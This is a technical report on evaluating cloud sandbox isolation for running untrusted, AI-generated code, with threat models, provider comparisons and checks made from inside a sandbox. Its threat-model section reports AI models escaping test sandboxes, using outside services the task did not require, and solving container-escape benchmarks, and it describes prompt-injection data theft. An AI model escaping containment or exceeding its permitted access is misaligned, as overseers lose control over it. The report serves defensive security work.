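# Assessing the isolation of cloud sandbox services before running untrusted code

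## What a hosted sandbox is and what its customer has to trust

A hosted sandbox is a disposable computing environment that a company rents to run code it does not trust. The provider runs the service, the customer buys it, and a tenant is any customer whose code shares the provider's machines. Customers start, use and stop sandboxes through the provider's programming interface and never handle the machines themselves.

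Much untrusted code now comes from AI models. An assistant asked to analyse a spreadsheet will often write a short Python script, which the application around it then has to run somewhere, usually before anyone has read it. The script may contain a mistake, or it may be harmful because a stranger planted instructions in the spreadsheet. The customer rents a sandbox to limit the damage in either case, but whether the sandbox does so depends on hardware and software that the customer mostly cannot inspect.

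### One request, from start to finish

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a hosted sandbox for AI agents called AgentCore Code Interpreter. The customer's application first requests a session. According to AWS's *StartCodeInterpreterSession*, the request includes the identifier of a code interpreter that the customer has already set up, a name for the session and, optionally, a time limit. AWS returns a session identifier and the time of creation. The application then sends the script, reads the output as a stream of results and stops the session, which takes about a dozen lines of Python in AWS's published example. If the application doesn't stop the session, it ends automatically after 15 minutes or after the limit the customer chose, which can be up to eight hours.

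The provider's half of a request's path is harder to observe. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes it for Lambda, an older AWS service that runs customers' functions on demand. A front-end server authenticates the request and loads the function's settings. A routing service then looks for a machine with a free slot for that function. If there is none, a placement service picks a machine, typically in under 20 milliseconds, and has it prepare one. Each slot is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few emulated devices. A microVM boots in about an eighth of a second, which is too slow for a waiting user, so every machine keeps a few ready. A managing process on the machine passes the request to a helper program inside the microVM, the customer's code runs, and the response returns the same way.

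One such machine holds hundreds or thousands of microVMs. The managing process serves all of them and has to read whatever each one sends back, so hostile code can attack through its output as well as through what it does while running. For this reason, Agache and colleagues treat the protocol between that process and the microVM as a security boundary in its own right.

The provider then destroys the sandbox, but how soon and how completely varies between services. AWS's *Session management* says that the provider terminates the microVM and sanitizes its memory at the end of a session. It also gives a 30-day retention policy for session data, and a customer who needs the data gone would need to ask what that policy covers. E2B, which specialises in sandboxes for agents, says in *Sandbox lifecycle* that a sandbox can be paused instead of killed when its time runs out, and can then keep its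 full state indefinitely. Lambda, as Agache and colleagues described it, reuses a microVM for many successive calls of one function for up to 12 hours, and a variable left over from one call is still there in the next. This is harmless if all the calls belong to one person, but if a customer serves many users from the same sandbox, the leftover state becomes what *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running AI agents on shared clusters, calls a channel for contamination between sessions.

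### The machinery of separation

The **kernel** is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. A **process** is a running program with its own memory, such as the Python interpreter that executes the model's script. A process cannot reach the disk directly. To open a file of sales figures, the interpreter makes a **system call**, a request to the kernel, and the processor switches to kernel code that checks permissions and fetches the data. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, according to Agache and colleagues, and a typical Ubuntu installation of 2015 needed 224. Each call runs kernel code, and a mistake in that code may give the caller control of the whole machine. A sandbox's **attack surface** is the code outside the sandbox that code inside it can cause to run.

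Linux has several tools for restricting a process. One is the **namespace**, which makes a group of processes appear to have their own copy of a system-wide resource (Linux man-pages, *namespaces(7)*). For example, if a sandbox has its own namespace for process IDs, a script inside it can list only the programs running in that sandbox.

**Control groups** limit and count the memory, processor time and other resources that a group of processes uses. A script that fills memory in an endless loop fails when it reaches its group's limit, and other groups keep their share.

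A **seccomp filter** is a list of the system calls a process may make. It checks each call's number and direct arguments but cannot follow a pointer to data elsewhere in memory, so it can block opening files altogether but cannot allow one file name and refuse another. Permitted calls still run ordinary kernel code, and the Linux kernel documentation warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Filters are also useful around the isolation software itself, in case an attacker takes it over. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured five products on one server. The filter around Firecracker, a microVM program, allowed 55 calls, and the one around gVisor, described below, allowed 84. The only container product had no filter on the process examined.

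Virtual machines also need a **hypervisor** and a **virtual machine monitor** (VMM). The hypervisor is the software that uses processor features to run virtual machines; on Linux it is usually KVM, a part of the kernel. The VMM is the program that creates each machine and emulates its devices. When a script in a virtual machine saves a file, the machine's own kernel writes to what it treats as a disk, and the hypervisor passes the operation to the VMM, which writes to a file on the real machine. VMMs vary widely in size. Agache and colleagues report that QEMU, the long-established general-purpose VMM, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and 40 emulated devices, while Firecracker, which offers little beyond a disk, a network card and a serial port, has roughly 50,000 lines.

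### Whose kernel answers the guest's system calls?

The provider's physical or virtual machine is the host, and the environment inside the sandbox is the guest. An escape happens when code in the guest gains the ability to read, change or run things on the host. Several designs aim to prevent this, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by which kernel handles the guest's system calls.

A **container** is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine, built from the namespaces, control groups and filters just described. The host's kernel handles their system calls. In the tests by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, the kernel version reported inside the container was 6.8.0-100-generic, the same as the host's. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* states that one vulnerability in the shared kernel is enough for escape. Tighter filters help, but every system call they block breaks some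 program that needs it.

**gVisor**, an open-source project from Google, is an ordinary program on the host that acts as the guest's kernel, with its own version of the Linux system calls written in Go. When a guest process requests its own process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table without involving the host's kernel. Other requests do lead to calls on the host, but gVisor makes those itself, from a short permitted list. The developers argue, in an introduction for security researchers, that an attacker would have to break both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and the guest can't use kernel features that gVisor lacks.

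A **language runtime**, such as a WebAssembly runtime or the V8 engine for JavaScript, carries out the guest program's instructions and calls the host's kernel for the operations it permits. There is no separate guest kernel, and the program normally makes no system calls of its own. Some runtimes put several tenants' programs in one process, which weakens their resistance to side channels. These leak information through timing or shared caches without breaking any access rule. AWS ruled out language runtimes for Lambda because customers bring arbitrary compiled programs. A Python script that depends on compiled numerical libraries can run into the same problem.

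In a **microVM**, the guest's own kernel handles the program's system calls. It can offer every Linux feature because the design already assumes that an attacker may control it; reaching the host takes a further flaw in the VMM, the hypervisor or the hardware. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives each agent job a fresh microVM, chose Firecracker as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to do this. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualization hardware by itself makes a system neither more nor less secure, and that code that emulates a device can be more complicated than a simple system call. gVisor is a rival design, but the point about device code is sound, and it is why the size of the VMM matters.

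The word "container" also means a way of packaging software, and a service that accepts container packages may well run each one in a microVM. Kata Containers, an open-source project, does this.

### The layers a customer trusts

With every type of sandbox, the customer has to trust more than the component it is named after. The table lists what the customer relies on, from the hardware up. Containers and language runtimes have no guest kernel, so for them the row for the guest kernel and disk image covers only the disk image.

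| Layer | What the customer can check | What only the provider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and its firmware | The processor name shown in the guest, often a generic one | Firmware version; whether two tenants can use one core at the same time |
| Host's kernel, including the hypervisor | The version, but normally only from inside a container | Version, missing fixes, configuration |
| VMM, gVisor, container or language runtime | Source code, where it is public | The version in use and the restrictions around it |
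| Guest's kernel and disk image | Nearly everything, by running commands inside | How the provider built its standard images |
| Network rules and credentials | Its own settings; which connections succeed from inside | The firewalls and proxies that enforce those settings |
| Control plane | Documentation; the behaviour of the public interface | Separation of tenants' requests, snapshots and logs; wiping of memory; staff access |

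The control plane is the set of systems that create, schedule and manage sandboxes, such as Lambda's front end and placement service. A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's memory and disk that the provider can use to start new sandboxes.

Public source code gives a customer only limited information about a hosted service. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could read in E2B's published code which Firecracker version a self-hosted installation uses by default, but they had to record the version used by E2B's hosted service as opaque. They also measured the filters mentioned above by examining processes on a host they controlled, which a customer of a hosted service cannot do. They assumed an operator who runs a sandbox on its own, trusted infrastructure, and left out attacks between tenants, hardware side channels and the control plane. A customer of a hosted service has to assess all three in addition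 to comparing isolation software.

The sandbox's security also depends on the customer's own choices. When setting up a code interpreter, AWS customers select a network mode and a role that determines which other AWS resources the code may reach. Strong isolation from the host does not stop a script from sending the customer's data out through a permitted connection or using a credential left in the guest. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) therefore separates the boundary towards the host from the boundary towards the network.

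### What a CVE and a CVSS score tell a buyer

A flaw reported in any of these layers usually receives a public identifier called a CVE, such as CVE-2024-50264, and a severity rating from 0 to 10 called a CVSS score. The score comes from a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network, what access they need and what they gain. It rates the flaw in general, and a provider's design can make the same flaw much more or less serious.

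CVE-2024-50264 was a memory error in the part of the Linux kernel that handles connections between virtual machines and their hosts. A program already running on an affected machine could use it to gain the kernel's privileges. Kernel developers fixed it in November 2024. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, the flaw affects containers directly, affects a microVM only through the guest's own kernel, and mostly does not affect gVisor, which does not forward that kind of connection. Its CVSS severity score is 7.8 out of 10. CVSS gives a flaw a lower score if the attacker must already be running code on the machine, but this condition does not reduce the risk to a sandbox provider, because every tenant can run code there.

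Scores for the same flaw can also differ. CVE-2026-27211 was a flaw in how Cloud Hypervisor, another VMM, handled disk images, and it could expose the host's data to code in a guest. The fix came out with the advisory in February 2026. The flaw was scored 7.2 in GitHub's database and 9.1 in the official CVE record. The two assessments differed only in whether they classed the attack as local or over the network.

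Reading an isolation program's CVEs is more informative than counting them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 11 CVEs in the two years to May 2026 across the five isolation programs they studied, compared with about 3,500 for the Linux kernel. One of the five, libkrun, had none, but it also had no public programme of fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input), and they conclude that most likely nobody has looked hard for flaws. A long list may equally reflect a project that searches for its own faults. Flaws in a provider's private control plane often get no CVE because customers have nothing to install. A published fix doesn't protect customers until the provider is running it on its hosts.

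### The order of the assessment

The assessment starts with what the sandbox has to withstand, then establishes which isolation the provider actually uses. The type of isolation determines whether the checks for containers, for gVisor and language runtimes, or for microVMs and their host apply. The assessment then covers leaks through shared hardware and snapshots, followed by network access, credentials and the control plane. The customer can lose data through any of these last three even if no code escapes the sandbox. The last step before the decision is to check how quickly the provider patches and how good its outside testing is.

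## Deciding what the sandbox has to withstand

Before comparing providers, the customer should write down who might control the code in the sandbox and what that code could harm. Security engineers call this a threat model, and it determines which evidence is relevant. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that an operator whose threat model differs from theirs needs different evidence.

### Who may control the code

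The least sinister possibility is that the model makes a mistake and nobody intends harm. A faulty script may fill the memory, delete the wrong files or call a paid service ten thousand times. It won't try to get around limits, so ordinary caps on memory, processor time, disk space and running time are enough, along with a working folder that holds copies of files instead of the originals. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was still mainly concerned about agents accidentally damaging infrastructure, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

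An outsider can also steer the model with instructions hidden in a file or web page, which is called prompt injection. Code written under such instructions rarely needs to escape the sandbox, because the data the attacker wants is usually already inside and the code only has to read it and send it out. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Its list for AI agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), puts this kind of hijacking first and cites EchoLeak, a case in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data silently.

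File and network limits are the main protection here. NVIDIA recommends blocking connections to arbitrary sites, which prevents data theft and remote control of the sandbox unless the attacker has a further exploit. It also recommends blocking changes to configuration files wherever they are, because programs outside the sandbox may later load them. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for agents, attributes the danger to having private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in the same context. It proposes splitting the task so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never sees that content. This works well for analysing a spreadsheet, but is much harder for a research assistant that has to read one web page to know which page to open next.

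Sometimes the attacker supplies the code directly. Models occasionally invent the name of a software package, and Prasakis lists malware installed through such names among the risks of coding agents. Network limits help less here, since a sandbox that may connect only to the public package index can still download a malicious package from it. Attackers can also upload malicious code to products that let users run their own programs. In both cases, the attacker can prepare an attack on the host in advance, so the sandbox needs escape resistance. It also needs to keep users apart from one another. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, mentions a system in which missing file isolation let data leak between sessions.

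Finally, a capable model may try to escape on its own because the sandbox keeps it from reaching its goal. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* reported. OpenAI has also described a UK AISI test in which a model used real outside accounts and services that the task did not require. UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour.

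Both incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence about an agent that sorts invoices. Unlike a malicious package, a model that does look for a way out can try one approach after another for hours. Escape resistance, network limits, short-lived sandboxes and supervision all matter against such a model. *Isolation Levels*, the sandbox documentation from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, warns that "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does", and recommends that a person approve tool calls in high-risk runs.

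### How good models are at escaping

SandboxEscapeBench, a test that the University of Oxford and UK AISI published in March 2026, puts a model in a container with a known misconfiguration or flaw and tells it to escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reported that the best models initially succeeded in about half their attempts and never at the two hardest of five difficulty levels. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once.

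The newer models had 40 times the token budget (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes), so better models don't account for the whole jump. The testers had also planted the weaknesses, and nobody was monitoring for attacks. The results therefore don't measure how likely a model is to escape from a well-run service, but they do show that a container with a known weakness will not hold a capable model that is trying to get out. Many of the original runs cost only about a dollar each.

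Virtual machines have also been less secure than many engineers expected. In August 2026, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6-Cyber to attack an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. OpenAI trained this model to find and exploit flaws and offers it only to vetted security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026).

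Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports three escapes by an AI model, although the first was a crash of the host. The model began with a published flaw that an engineer had not yet patched. After an update, it used flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of Linux, and after a further manual update, it found new ones in the virtualization software. The engineer mainly restarted the machine. The test used one computer with an older Linux distribution and some processor protections switched off, so a provider's hosts should be harder targets. Against Firecracker, the same model locked up the machine but did not escape.

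In October, within about two months of Firecracker's good result, the researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, his team, using OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, turned the flaw into a full escape from a Firecracker microVM. An attacker who controlled a guest could gain full control of the host. The team ran Firecracker without the restrictions that normally surround it, and AWS said its own EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected. Companies that run their own hosts with the affected kind of networking had to install a new kernel. Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had released fixed versions by the end of October, while Ubuntu and SUSE were still working on theirs.

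### What the customer could lose

The customer's own data in the sandbox is the easiest thing to lose, because the script has to read the spreadsheet to analyse it. The customer can only limit what data goes into the sandbox and what may leave it.

The rest of the customer's cloud account is at risk if the sandbox contains a credential, such as a password or access key, that works elsewhere. An attacker who finds one doesn't need to escape the sandbox, because the cloud provider will treat requests made with it as the customer's own. A key to the customer's main database exposes every record in it, even if the sandbox holds only one small file. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a containment test, includes searches for credentials in files, in databases and in the cloud's metadata service, an internal address from which a machine can obtain temporary keys.

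An attacker normally can't reach other tenants' data without escaping to the host or finding a fault in the control plane. Providers treat exposure of this data as the most serious loss, and their bug bounties reflect that. In 2026 Vercel, which sells sandboxes that run in Firecracker, offered $1 million in rewards for breaking them. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, the targets included reaching the host, reaching or crashing another tenant's sandbox, and stealing credentials. The highest single reward, $50,000, was for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another tenant's data.

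### Neighbours, and machines without them

A customer that runs only harmless code still needs strong isolation on a shared machine, because an attack can start in somebody else's sandbox. Yibelo found PwnEscape during Vercel's challenge. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* describes the award notice, which covered reading and changing other tenants' data and running code in their environments. Running only harmless code would not have protected those tenants. A customer usually can't find out who shares its machine, let alone inspect their programs, so it should assume that at least one of them is hostile.

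Neighbours can also do damage by crashing the host they share. The model that Trail of Bits tested locked up the host and inconvenienced one engineer, but the same crash on a provider's machine with hundreds of microVMs would stop every tenant's work. A customer that cannot tolerate interruptions therefore has a reason to care about its neighbours even if its data is public.

The alternative is single-tenant use, in which the provider reserves machines for one customer. An escape then reaches only that customer's other sandboxes and whatever the provider keeps on the host, and other customers can no longer spy on the customer's sandboxes through shared processors. The sandbox needs less escape resistance, but it still needs some. If the customer's product serves a thousand users, one user's malicious file may threaten the others. The customer may also still share the control plane with other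 customers.

METR runs its own sandboxes on shared machines and still offers a strict level that keeps each sandbox off the machine's shared kernel. None of its hardened environments supports GPUs, so tasks that need one run in an ordinary container. If such a task also involves untrusted code, METR advises either dedicated infrastructure or compensating measures, such as removing internet access and monitoring more closely. Dedicated machines are therefore a sensible substitute where stronger isolation is unavailable, though they don't protect against prompt injection or stolen credentials.

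### The requirements form

A requirement should specify what the sandbox must prevent. "We need microVMs" is a poor one because it only names a product type. AI Engineer, a site for software developers, recommends writing enforceable claims with evidence for each, such as a test showing that the sandbox refuses outgoing connections. Its questions cover what may enter and leave the sandbox, what resources the code may consume, whose authority the code has, what survives afterwards and what happens if isolation fails.

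Three levels are enough to sort the answers:

- **Low:** the sandbox has to withstand mistakes. Resource limits, disposable files and a carefully configured container will do.
- **Elevated:** outsiders may influence the code, or the sandbox holds something valuable. The customer should also require a short list of permitted connections, credentials limited to the task, and a barrier between the guest and the host's kernel. METR accepts gVisor as such a barrier. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is stricter and, as Marchand and colleagues report, recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum.
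- **Hostile:** somebody may be working on an escape, with time and perhaps with flaws that nobody has published. No provider can promise to stop every such attempt. The customer should therefore also require prompt patching, active monitoring, evidence that the provider separates tenants, and a plan that limits the damage if an escape succeeds.

The customer takes the highest level that any answer produces, and counts "we don't know" as yes. If every answer is no, the level is low. A company with confidential data on shared machines gets "hostile" even if its own code is harmless, because other customers' code on those machines may not be. It can lower the level by putting less data in the sandbox or by paying for reserved machines, provided no other answer also produces "hostile". The worked assessment later in this report applies the form to one customer.

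| Question | Level if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Can files, messages or web pages from outside the organisation reach the model or its code? | Elevated |
| 2. Can the code install packages that nobody in the organisation has checked? | Elevated |
| 3. Can people outside the organisation submit programs of their own? | Hostile |
| 4. Does the task involve finding or exploiting security flaws, or does a model skilled at this run for hours without supervision? | Hostile |
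| 5. Does the sandbox hold data or credentials whose loss would cause serious harm? | Elevated |
| 6. If the answer to question 5 is yes, do other tenants' sandboxes run on the same machines? | Hostile |

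## Finding out which isolation a provider really uses

A customer that knows which isolation level it needs still has to find out which one each provider uses. Comparison pages contradicted one another on this in 2026, though they look like the quickest way to find out.

E2B's head of engineering, Srnka (2026), states in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that every E2B sandbox runs in its own Firecracker microVM. The developer blog LogRocket and Modal's *Best microVM Sandboxes for AI Code Execution in 2026* also list E2B as a Firecracker microVM. Novita AI's July 2026 comparison, *What Are the Best AI Sandbox Solutions?*, instead lists it as a Docker container that customers cannot self-host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed E2B on a server they controlled, so Novita AI was wrong about self-hosting too.

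Carelessness is at least as likely as bias to explain the mistake about E2B. Novita AI sells Firecracker sandboxes and competes with E2B, but the same page also makes a competitor look better than it is, by listing Daytona as a Firecracker microVM when its default is a container. A customer that needed a barrier between the guest and the host's kernel, and trusted this page, would have rejected E2B and accepted Daytona's default.

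Novita AI lists Modal as a "container", LogRocket lists it as gVisor, and Modal lists itself as "VM and gVisor". These entries conflict less than they seem to, because one provider may sell several kinds of sandbox but get only a one-word label in a comparison table.

### Reading the provider's own documentation

The provider's documentation is a better source, though the overview page may not be enough. Daytona's *Sandboxes* says each sandbox has "a dedicated kernel", but its next paragraph says sandboxes run as Linux containers by default, and the first claim cannot be true of a container. Daytona's *Isolation* mentions a separate kernel only for the virtual machines that customers can choose instead, so the hosted default was still a container as of November 2026. Daytona's GPU sandboxes are also containers, each with a GPU that no other sandbox can use at the same time.

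Daytona's hosted service appears to include Sysbox in its default isolation, with a virtual machine as the stronger option. Sysbox starts containers with tighter separation than Docker normally provides, although the host's kernel still handles their system calls. LogRocket describes both Kata and Sysbox as optional extras at Daytona, but for Sysbox this seems to be wrong or out of date. The installer described in Daytona's *Customer Managed Compute*, for customers who supply their own machines, selects Sysbox unless somebody changes the setting. Daytona also wrote in a security notice about its hosted service that nothing had breached the Sysbox boundary. Customers who want to know whether Kata creates the virtual machines will have to ask Daytona.

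The notice concerned Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic code. According to Daytona's *Security Update* (2026), an ordinary program on an affected machine could change the kernel's in-memory copies of files and so gain higher privileges. On a host with several tenants, one sandbox could in theory have corrupted files that another was reading. Daytona reported that it had fixed all its infrastructure within 12 hours of the disclosure on 29 April 2026 and had no evidence of an attack. Srnka explained that E2B was unaffected because its sandboxes don't share a kernel and it leaves the vulnerable feature out of the kernels it builds.

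Notices like these are among the best sources on a provider's isolation. To say whether a kernel flaw affected them, both companies had to explain who shares a kernel with whom.

Modal's phrase "VM and gVisor" refers to two products, a full virtual machine and a gVisor sandbox, though it could easily be read as two layers around the same sandbox. A customer that needs a virtual machine should ask which product Modal starts by default and confirm that it is getting the virtual machine. The title of Modal's comparison isn't much help, since it describes the list as microVMs but the list includes Daytona.

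Cloudflare documents its sandbox as an "isolated Linux container", and Cloudflare's *Architecture* describes it as a combination of three Cloudflare services, including one called Containers. Since some services run each container inside a microVM, the name alone doesn't show which kernel the code uses. According to LogRocket, Worker Loader, a separate Cloudflare product, runs code in the V8 JavaScript engine. Knowing that code runs on Cloudflare is therefore not enough to determine how it is isolated.

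Google's Agent Sandbox uses gVisor, according to LogRocket, and runs on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a service for managing large numbers of containers. An open-source project of the same name also documents gVisor and points users who want a separate kernel to Kata. The operator switches Kata on by changing one field in the sandbox's settings, but the host must be able to run virtual machines inside a virtual machine. Customers of Google's managed service should ask whether they can make the same change.

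The table below covers April to November 2026. "Second-hand" means the entry relies on LogRocket's August comparison, and "ask" marks a point to settle with the provider.

| Service | Default isolation | Stronger option | Customers share hosts? | Customer's own cloud account? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | Already a microVM | Ask | Yes, for enterprise customers (second-hand) | Srnka, April; LogRocket, August |
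| Modal | gVisor or a virtual machine; ask which is the default | Virtual machine | Ask | No, managed service only (second-hand) | Modal, November; LogRocket, August |
| Daytona | Container, apparently with Sysbox | Linux or Windows virtual machine | Yes; ask what a "dedicated" region reserves | Yes | Daytona, April to November |
| Vercel Sandbox | Firecracker microVM (second-hand) | Already a microVM | Probably, since its bug bounty covers attacks on other tenants | No, managed service only (second-hand) | LogRocket, August |
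| Cloudflare Sandbox | Container; ask whether each has its own virtual machine | Ask | Ask | No, managed service only (second-hand) | Cloudflare and LogRocket, August |
| Fly.io Sprites | Firecracker microVM (second-hand) | Already a microVM | Ask | No, managed service only (second-hand) | LogRocket, August |
| AWS AgentCore | MicroVM; Firecracker (second-hand) | Already a microVM | Ask | Customers use it through an AWS account, but AWS runs the hosts | AWS documentation; LogRocket, August |
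| Google Agent Sandbox | gVisor (second-hand) | Kata in the open-source project; ask about the managed service | Ask | Yes, on GKE or self-hosted (second-hand) | LogRocket, August; Agent Sandbox, April |

The column on shared hosts has the most gaps, and it determines whether a customer with confidential data falls under "elevated" or "hostile". Daytona's *Architecture* at least explains that each of its machines holds several sandboxes and belongs to a shared or dedicated region.

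Using one's own cloud account can remove other tenants from the hosts, but it gives the customer more work. Daytona maintains the machines in its own regions, while customers who bring their own machines have to manage them. A small company may well patch its hosts more slowly than the provider would.

### Comparing the inside with the outside

A few commands in the customer's own sandbox can show whether the documentation matches what is running. Reading the kernel version, the list of devices, the amount of memory and the hardware names is harmless, because programs do it routinely. Scanning the provider's network or trying a known exploit requires the provider's permission.

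The results are easier to interpret with examples from a machine where researchers could inspect both the guest and the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov rented one physical server from the hosting company Hetzner and installed five products on it with their default settings. They ran 28 probes in each product. Each probe read one item in the guest, such as the disk model, and compared it with the true value on the host. They counted a leak if the guest had received the host's value.

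All 140 comparisons took place within 401 milliseconds, so the host had little time to change between them. The researchers also separated out doubtful results. For example, some guests had the same full set of privileges as the test program on the host, but only because both ran as the administrator, so the researchers did not count this as a leak.

The study is a preprint with data up to May 2026. It covers only self-hosted products in their default settings and leaves out side channels and attacks between tenants. The Daytona installation in the study started containers with runc, Docker's usual program for this, whereas Daytona's hosted service appears to use Sysbox. A hosted Daytona sandbox might therefore show different values.

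| Product and isolation | Kernel version in the guest | Entries in the device folder | Memory reported | Processor name reported | Host details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (Firecracker microVM) | 6.1.158 | 128 | About 0.5 GB | Generic | 0 |
| microsandbox (libkrun microVM) | 6.12.68 | 116 | About 0.5 GB | Generic | 0 |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor microVM) | 6.12.8+ | 170 | About 18 GB | The host's | 1 |
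| gVisor | 4.19.0-gvisor | 15 | The host's 64 GB | "Unknown" | 2 |
| Daytona (container) | 6.8.0-100-generic | 268 | The host's 64 GB | The host's | 10 |

The **kernel version** is the quickest check. If it contains "gvisor", the sandbox almost certainly runs gVisor. An ending such as "-generic", which Ubuntu uses for its standard kernel, is inconclusive because the sandbox could be a container on an Ubuntu host or a virtual machine running Ubuntu's kernel. If the provider sells both containers and virtual machines, the customer can start one of each and compare their kernel versions.

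**Reported memory** is often more revealing. A kernel in a virtual machine can count only the memory that the VMM has given it. If a customer has ordered 1 GB and the sandbox reports 64 GB, the sandbox is probably a container or gVisor. According to Daytona's documentation, for example, two standard commands for counting processors and memory show the host's values, and customers have to look up their limits elsewhere. A figure that matches the order is weaker evidence, because some container software replaces the host's values with the sandbox's limits.

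The number of entries in the **device folder** varies too much between products of the same type to identify the type. The three microVMs in the study had between 116 and 170. The customer should look instead for a device that shouldn't be there. In Arrakis, ordinary programs could open the device that controls KVM, and it answered three read-only queries as a working hypervisor would. The researchers did not create a virtual machine through it, but code in the guest could presumably have done so and then reached more of the hypervisor's code. A customer that finds this device should ask why it is there.

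**Hardware names** can show where the provider rents its machines. Under gVisor and in the container, the field for the computer's model contained the host's value, which on a machine rented from AWS would be "Amazon EC2". The container also revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks. Two sandboxes that show the same serial number are very likely on the same machine, so a customer can check whether its own sandboxes share a host. An attacker could use the number to recognise a machine it had reached before.

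### What the number of leaks means

The leaks reveal the defences an attacker faces and may help it choose an attack, but none of them is itself an escape. Together, the container's kernel version and the processor's firmware revision also give some idea of which side-channel protections the host has.

The scores of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 10 distinguish the microVMs, gVisor and the container on this server, but they rank security poorly. Arrakis leaked the processor's name because of a default setting that its operator can change. gVisor leaked the amount of memory and the computer's model because it does not yet substitute its own values for them. Most of the container's leaks come from sharing the host's kernel, and the operator can't remove them with one setting. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against concluding that Arrakis, with one leak, isolates code better than gVisor, with two.

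The container's score also varies slightly between runs. In an earlier run, a disk from previous sandbox activity was still attached to the host, so the container's list of disk partitions differed from the host's and did not count as a leak. Customers who repeat such checks can expect small differences, which don't necessarily indicate an attack or a change in provider policy.

Signs of a virtual machine are the easiest to misread. Daytona publishes a template that sets up a customer's host as a virtual machine on AWS, and that host can hold many sandboxes. A program in one of its containers may correctly report that it is running on an Amazon virtual machine, but all the sandboxes in that virtual machine share a kernel. A customer who sees "Amazon EC2" knows who owns the hardware but still needs to find out how many sandboxes are in each virtual machine.

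### What stays hidden

In a microVM, the visible kernel version is the guest's, so it doesn't show whether the provider has patched the host. In a container, the customer sees the host's version, but Linux distributions often add security fixes to an older kernel without adopting the newer version number. An old version number is therefore a reason to ask the provider about a particular fix, but it seldom proves that the fix is missing.

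The checks also do not identify the neighbours. All five products hid the host's current load and uptime, so the customer could not even tell whether the machine was busy.

The VMM's privileges are invisible too, and hard to assess even with full access to the host. They can determine how much an attacker gains from a flaw in the VMM. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov first examined the VMM in Arrakis, they checked only the main one of its threads (the strands of work inside a process), found no seccomp filter and misclassified the product. They later checked all 33 threads and found a filter on 32.

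A check describes only one sandbox at one moment. The provider may use different hosts in another region or change its software next month. A few lines of code can record the kernel version and reported memory at the start of every session and raise an alert when they change, which would catch an accidental switch from a virtual machine to a container.

### Questions to put to the provider

The customer should send its remaining questions in writing and ask that an engineer answer them. The example answers below are illustrations, not quotations from any provider.

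| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If we change no settings, what separates a sandbox from the host on our plan and in our region? | "A Firecracker microVM" or "a container started with Sysbox", with a link to the documentation | "A secure, isolated environment" |
| 2. Does the kernel that handles our code's system calls serve any other sandbox? | "No, each sandbox starts its own kernel, and this is the version you will see." A plain "yes" is also a good answer | "Every sandbox has dedicated resources" |
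| 3. Which sandbox types or features use different isolation? | A list that covers GPU sandboxes, image building and free accounts | "All our sandboxes meet the same high standard" |
| 4. Can other customers' sandboxes run on our hosts? If you put containers in virtual machines, how many customers share each one? | A number or a clear rule, and the price of reserved machines | "We run on AWS, which isolates its virtual machines" |
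| 5. What restrictions apply on the host to the VMM, gVisor or the program that starts containers? | "It runs under an unprivileged account, with a seccomp filter on every thread and no access to other sandboxes' files" | "We follow industry best practice" |
| 6. Before you patched Copy Fail, could one tenant have changed files that another tenant's sandbox was reading? | "Yes, on these hosts, until this date" or "no, because no two sandboxes share a kernel" | "We have no evidence of exploitation" |
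| 7. If we use our own cloud account, does the isolation change, and who maintains the hosts? | The name of the isolation software and a list of each side's duties | "You will have full control" |
| 8. Will you tell us before you change any of this? | A notice period in the contract | "Our documentation is always up to date" |

Question 6 comes from Srnka, who also suggests asking providers of container-based services whether they have patched every host and how long they were exposed. Srnka works for a competitor of those services, but the questions are fair. It is just as fair to ask microVM providers whether their hosts used the networking code affected by PwnEscape, and whether Firecracker was running with its usual restrictions at the time.

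A provider's report that it found no evidence of an attack is useful, and is evasive only if it is the whole answer. Daytona reported finding none, but it also said how long it took to fix its hosts and acknowledged the theoretical path between tenants, which is the subject of the question.

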